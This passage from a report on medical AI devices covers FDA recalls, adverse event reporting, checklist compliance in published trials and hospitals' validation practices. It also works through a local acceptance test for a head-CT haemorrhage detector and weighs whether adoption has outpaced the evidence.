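| Not stated | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

Devices without a clinical study had three times the recall rate of those with one, but this does not show that the missing study was the cause. Whether a device combined software with hardware made more difference to recalls than any other factor the team examined, and a scanner can fail in ways that software alone cannot. In the team's statistical model, a typical radiology device that included hardware and had no reported safety problems had an estimated one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. The 95% intervals, 1.6% to 16.8% and 1.2% to 12.7%, largely overlap.

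Recalls also rarely concern diagnostic accuracy. Lin and colleagues found 113 recalls of 40 devices and attributed 85 of them (75%) to software problems, such as scans that went missing or appeared under the wrong patient. They gave one example for each device, and only one of the 40 examples involves software that was not sensitive enough.

### Adverse event reports

Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, which publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, studied 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose meter, account for 594 of them (63%). Neither reads medical images, although radiology devices make up three quarters of the FDA's list of AI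 devices.

The reports are also incomplete. None includes the location of the event, and 73% do not record whether a health professional reported it. Both reports of a death concerned the glucose meter, and in both cases the family indicated that the device was not to blame. In a later set of reports, Li and colleagues found a death that the manufacturer had classed as an injury. A stroke patient who could not speak had vomited and died during an MRI scan.

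The main problem is that a wrong prediction usually does not count as a malfunction, and better forms would not fix this. If software gives a patient an 80% risk of a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, it may still be working as designed, since one in five such patients should be healthy. Babic and colleagues point out that the fault can be seen only in a group of patients. If the software gave 100 patients a risk of 80% and only 30 were ill, it would be badly calibrated.

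The haemorrhage detector at Emory missed nearly three times as many bleeds as expected from its clearance file. Doctors cannot tell from a single case whether the miss was one of those expected, so they would have no particular reason to report it. Radiologists who found the bleed anyway would have even less reason to report the miss.

Staff also under-report problems with medical devices in general. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists as reasons that staff fail to connect the event with the device, do not know how to report it, or work in a culture of not reporting. Clinicians who find a tool useless may stop looking at it, and regulators never hear about it. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send quarterly updates on changes in training data and conditions of use. The FDA could still not calculate an error rate without knowing how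 many patients each device is used on.

### Reporting standards for published studies

Hospitals can also read any published studies of a product. Three checklists list what researchers should report: TRIPOD+AI for prediction models, STARD-AI for studies of diagnostic accuracy, and CONSORT-AI for randomised trials. The items include where the data came from, how the researchers chose the threshold, and which version of the software they tested.

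Martindale, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, checked 65 trials against the CONSORT-AI reporting checklist, published in September 2020. The median trial met 90% of the items. Only ten trials reported using the checklist, and only three of the 52 journals endorsed or required it, so most of the compliance probably reflects ordinary good practice in reporting trials.

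The missing 10% includes some of the information a hospital most needs. Trials often omitted the version of the algorithm, whether others could obtain it, and a reference to the protocol. Without the protocol, a reader cannot check whether the researchers changed their main outcome after seeing the results. Imaging studies do worse on a different checklist, CLAIM. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules* reports an average compliance of 63%. Complete reporting makes a study's weaknesses easier to see, but a fully reported trial can still be biased.

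### What hospitals check

Many US hospitals use predictive software without testing it on their own patients. Nong and colleagues found in 2025 that about 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. About two thirds of those hospitals had assessed the models' accuracy, and fewer had looked for bias, according to ICT&health's *AI in healthcare* (2026). More than one in five US hospitals therefore used a predictive model without having checked its accuracy. The hospitals reported their own practice, and an "assessment" could range from a full validation to a brief look at the vendor's figures.

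A later, higher estimate is that nearly 90% of US health systems use some form of AI, according to a report from a summit held by the medical journal *JAMA*, described in *JAMA: Medicine is flying blind on AI* (Medical Economics, 2025). The increase is smaller than it looks, because the later figure counts whole health systems instead of single hospitals and includes tools for scheduling and writing notes. Many of these tools fall outside FDA review.

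Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, is quoted in the same article as doubting that any US health system can validate an algorithm in clinical use. That is probably too sweeping, since Michigan, Emory and San Diego have published careful evaluations of software in use on their own patients. But these are university hospitals with their own data scientists, and a small hospital that relies on a vendor for its record system may have nobody who could do this.

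### Why adoption is uneven

Payment affects which AI products hospitals buy. By mid-2024 Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, had set payments for only about ten AI devices, according to IntuitionLabs. Without such a payment, a hospital has to recover the cost through time saved or extra procedures, which favours products with a quick return. Software that writes up consultations saves doctors about 20 minutes a day, as Estiri (2026) reports in the National Academy of Medicine commentary *The Opportunity Cost of Market Narratives in Health Care AI*. Mammography software that replaces second readings can save money only where programmes use double reading.

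Abulibdeh and colleagues instead criticize insurers for covering cleared devices whether or not they improve patients' health. The two points can both be true, because few devices have a payment of their own, and a company that wins one gains little by running an outcome trial afterwards.

Testing and monitoring also require staff to extract the data, establish the correct diagnoses and investigate when the alerts change, and these staffing costs continue after the purchase. Estiri writes that few institutions can specify the level of performance that would trigger a reassessment, and that almost none have clear lines of accountability.

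Liability for AI advice is unsettled because courts have decided few cases about it. A patient harmed by a missed diagnosis would normally sue the doctor or hospital, but American patients can in principle also sue the manufacturer. The US Supreme Court ruled in Medtronic v. Lohr (1996) that 510(k) clearance generally does not block such claims under state law, and in Riegel v. Medtronic (2008) that premarket approval blocks most of them. The patient would still have to show that the software caused the harm. In one MAUDE report, a man with a narrowed heart artery had a false negative result, which the manufacturer traced to an analyst's mistake rather than the software. A European Union directive that extends strict product liability to software applies to products sold from December 9, 2026.

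Poor integration can defeat a product even after a hospital has paid for it, as the British stethoscope and the German AI viewer showed.

### A local acceptance test

A hospital can learn much of what it needs to know by running the software on its own patients before anyone acts on the results. The example below assumes a hospital that does 1,000 head CT scans a month and runs a haemorrhage detector on them. The detector's accuracy and the share of scans that show bleeding (6.5%) are those measured at Emory.

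During silent running, the software analyses every scan, but clinicians do not see its output. The hospital continues until it has recorded about 140 haemorrhages, which takes a little over two months and 2,150 scans. The radiologists' reports provide most of the reference standard. A second radiologist reads the scans on which the software and the report disagree. This radiologist also reads a random sample of the scans that both marked clear, because the reports would not reveal haemorrhages that both missed.

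Suppose the software finds 114 of the 140 haemorrhages. Its sensitivity is 81%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 75% to 88%. The whole interval is below the 93.6% in the clearance file, so the shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance.

The hospital then looks for a threshold that would have caught 90% of the haemorrhages. The bell-curve approximation used earlier gives the likely false-alarm rate at that threshold.

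| 2,150 scans, 140 with bleeding | Manufacturer's threshold | Local threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Haemorrhages flagged | 114 | 126 |
| False alarms | 52 | 119 |
| Positive predictive value | 69% | 51% |

The lower threshold finds 12 more haemorrhages and raises 67 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a flag does. A false alarm does little harm if it only moves a scan up the queue, but more if it leads to a phone call to a surgeon at night. The hospital should confirm the new threshold on the next two months of scans, since a threshold usually performs slightly better on the cases used to choose it than on new ones. Changing the threshold will not help if the software ranks patients badly. If a product's threshold is fixed, the hospital has to ask the manufacturer to change it or decline the product.

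**Subgroup check.** The hospital compares sensitivity across sexes, age groups, ethnic groups, scanners and departments. At Emory, for example, the detector was less sensitive in outpatients. With 140 cases, this check can reveal only large gaps. At a sensitivity of 90%, the margin of error is about seven points for women if they make up half the cases, and about 16 points for a group with 14 cases. The hospital therefore has to keep collecting cases after the software goes live, or combine its results with those of other hospitals.

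Before launch, the hospital writes down a stopping rule, including what result would make it switch the software off and who has the authority to do so. For example, the hospital could review results after every 50 haemorrhages, about three weeks' worth, and pause the software if it has missed ten or more.

| True sensitivity | Chance of a pause at each review |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2% |
| 80% | 56% |
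| 75% | 84% |

This rule would detect a serious failure within a few weeks. But with about 16 reviews a year, software that still worked properly would have roughly a one in three chance of being paused unnecessarily at least once. A stricter rule would cause fewer unnecessary pauses but take longer to detect a real fault.

Once radiologists can see the software's output, they may miss what it misses, as the British mammography readers did, and the hospital will then undercount the software's missed bleeds. To guard against this, the hospital can have a radiologist read a small random sample of scans without the software. It should also repeat a short silent run after each major update, so it needs a contract that requires the vendor to announce updates.

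A hospital with 100 head scans a month would need nearly two years to collect 140 haemorrhages. Small hospitals would have to pool their cases or rely on a larger partner. According to epocrates, Abulibdeh and colleagues suggest that health systems keep "AI formularies", similar to the lists of drugs a hospital has agreed to use. A committee would vet each tool against local standards and track it afterwards.

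This test measures only accuracy. To measure the effect on care, a hospital could switch the software on for randomly chosen days, as the LungIMPACT team did, or give it to a random half of its clinicians first, as Penda did in Nairobi.

### Has adoption outrun the evidence?

Becker's Hospital Review's *Viewpoint* summarises an argument that Jenna Wiens of the University of Michigan and Anna Goldenberg of the University of Toronto made in *Nature Medicine* in April 2026. They say most research measures how well algorithms perform on stored or tightly controlled data, and good performance there does not guarantee a benefit in the clinic. They add that research funding may reward novelty over careful evaluation. They ask for more randomised trials and prospective studies, patient-centred outcomes, monitoring after installation, and stronger reporting and regulatory standards. An editorial in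 the same journal that month said that claims of clinical impact are becoming more common without any agreement on the evidence they need, according to Tangermann's *Top Medical Journal Publishes Searing Article Warning Against Medical AI*.

Wiens also worries about effects that nobody is measuring. Software that writes clinical notes is popular with doctors, but it might change how they think about patients, or how students learn to think about them. Studies often measure whether clinicians like such tools but seldom whether patients do better. Estiri adds that ineffective software takes money and time away from treatments that work.

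The strongest reply is that waiting also harms patients, most of all where specialists are scarce. Software that performed worse than a specialist could still do a great deal of good in those places. Without the software, a patient in Boston still has a radiologist or an eye doctor, but a patient in Thailand may wait a long time for a result or never be examined. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 people in an unscreened district have retinopathy that threatens their sight. Software with the accuracy measured in the Thai clinics would flag about 46 of them, along with about 48 people who do not have it. Even if only half of those flagged reached a specialist, about 23 people per 1,000 could have treatment that they would otherwise have missed or had too late.

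The argument holds only if someone can treat the patients whom the software flags, and the Thai referral figures leave that in doubt. It is also least safe to rely on in districts without an eye doctor, where it seems most persuasive. Abulibdeh and colleagues warn that FDA clearance often opens the way for sales in low- and middle-income countries, where nobody may have tested the product on local patients. A district without an eye doctor is unlikely to have anyone who could run an acceptance test.

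The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Wiens does not want to halt adoption and evaluation need not delay it. Few health ministries can equip every clinic at once. If they chose at random which clinics went first, the clinics still waiting would serve as a comparison group, and the rollout would take no longer.
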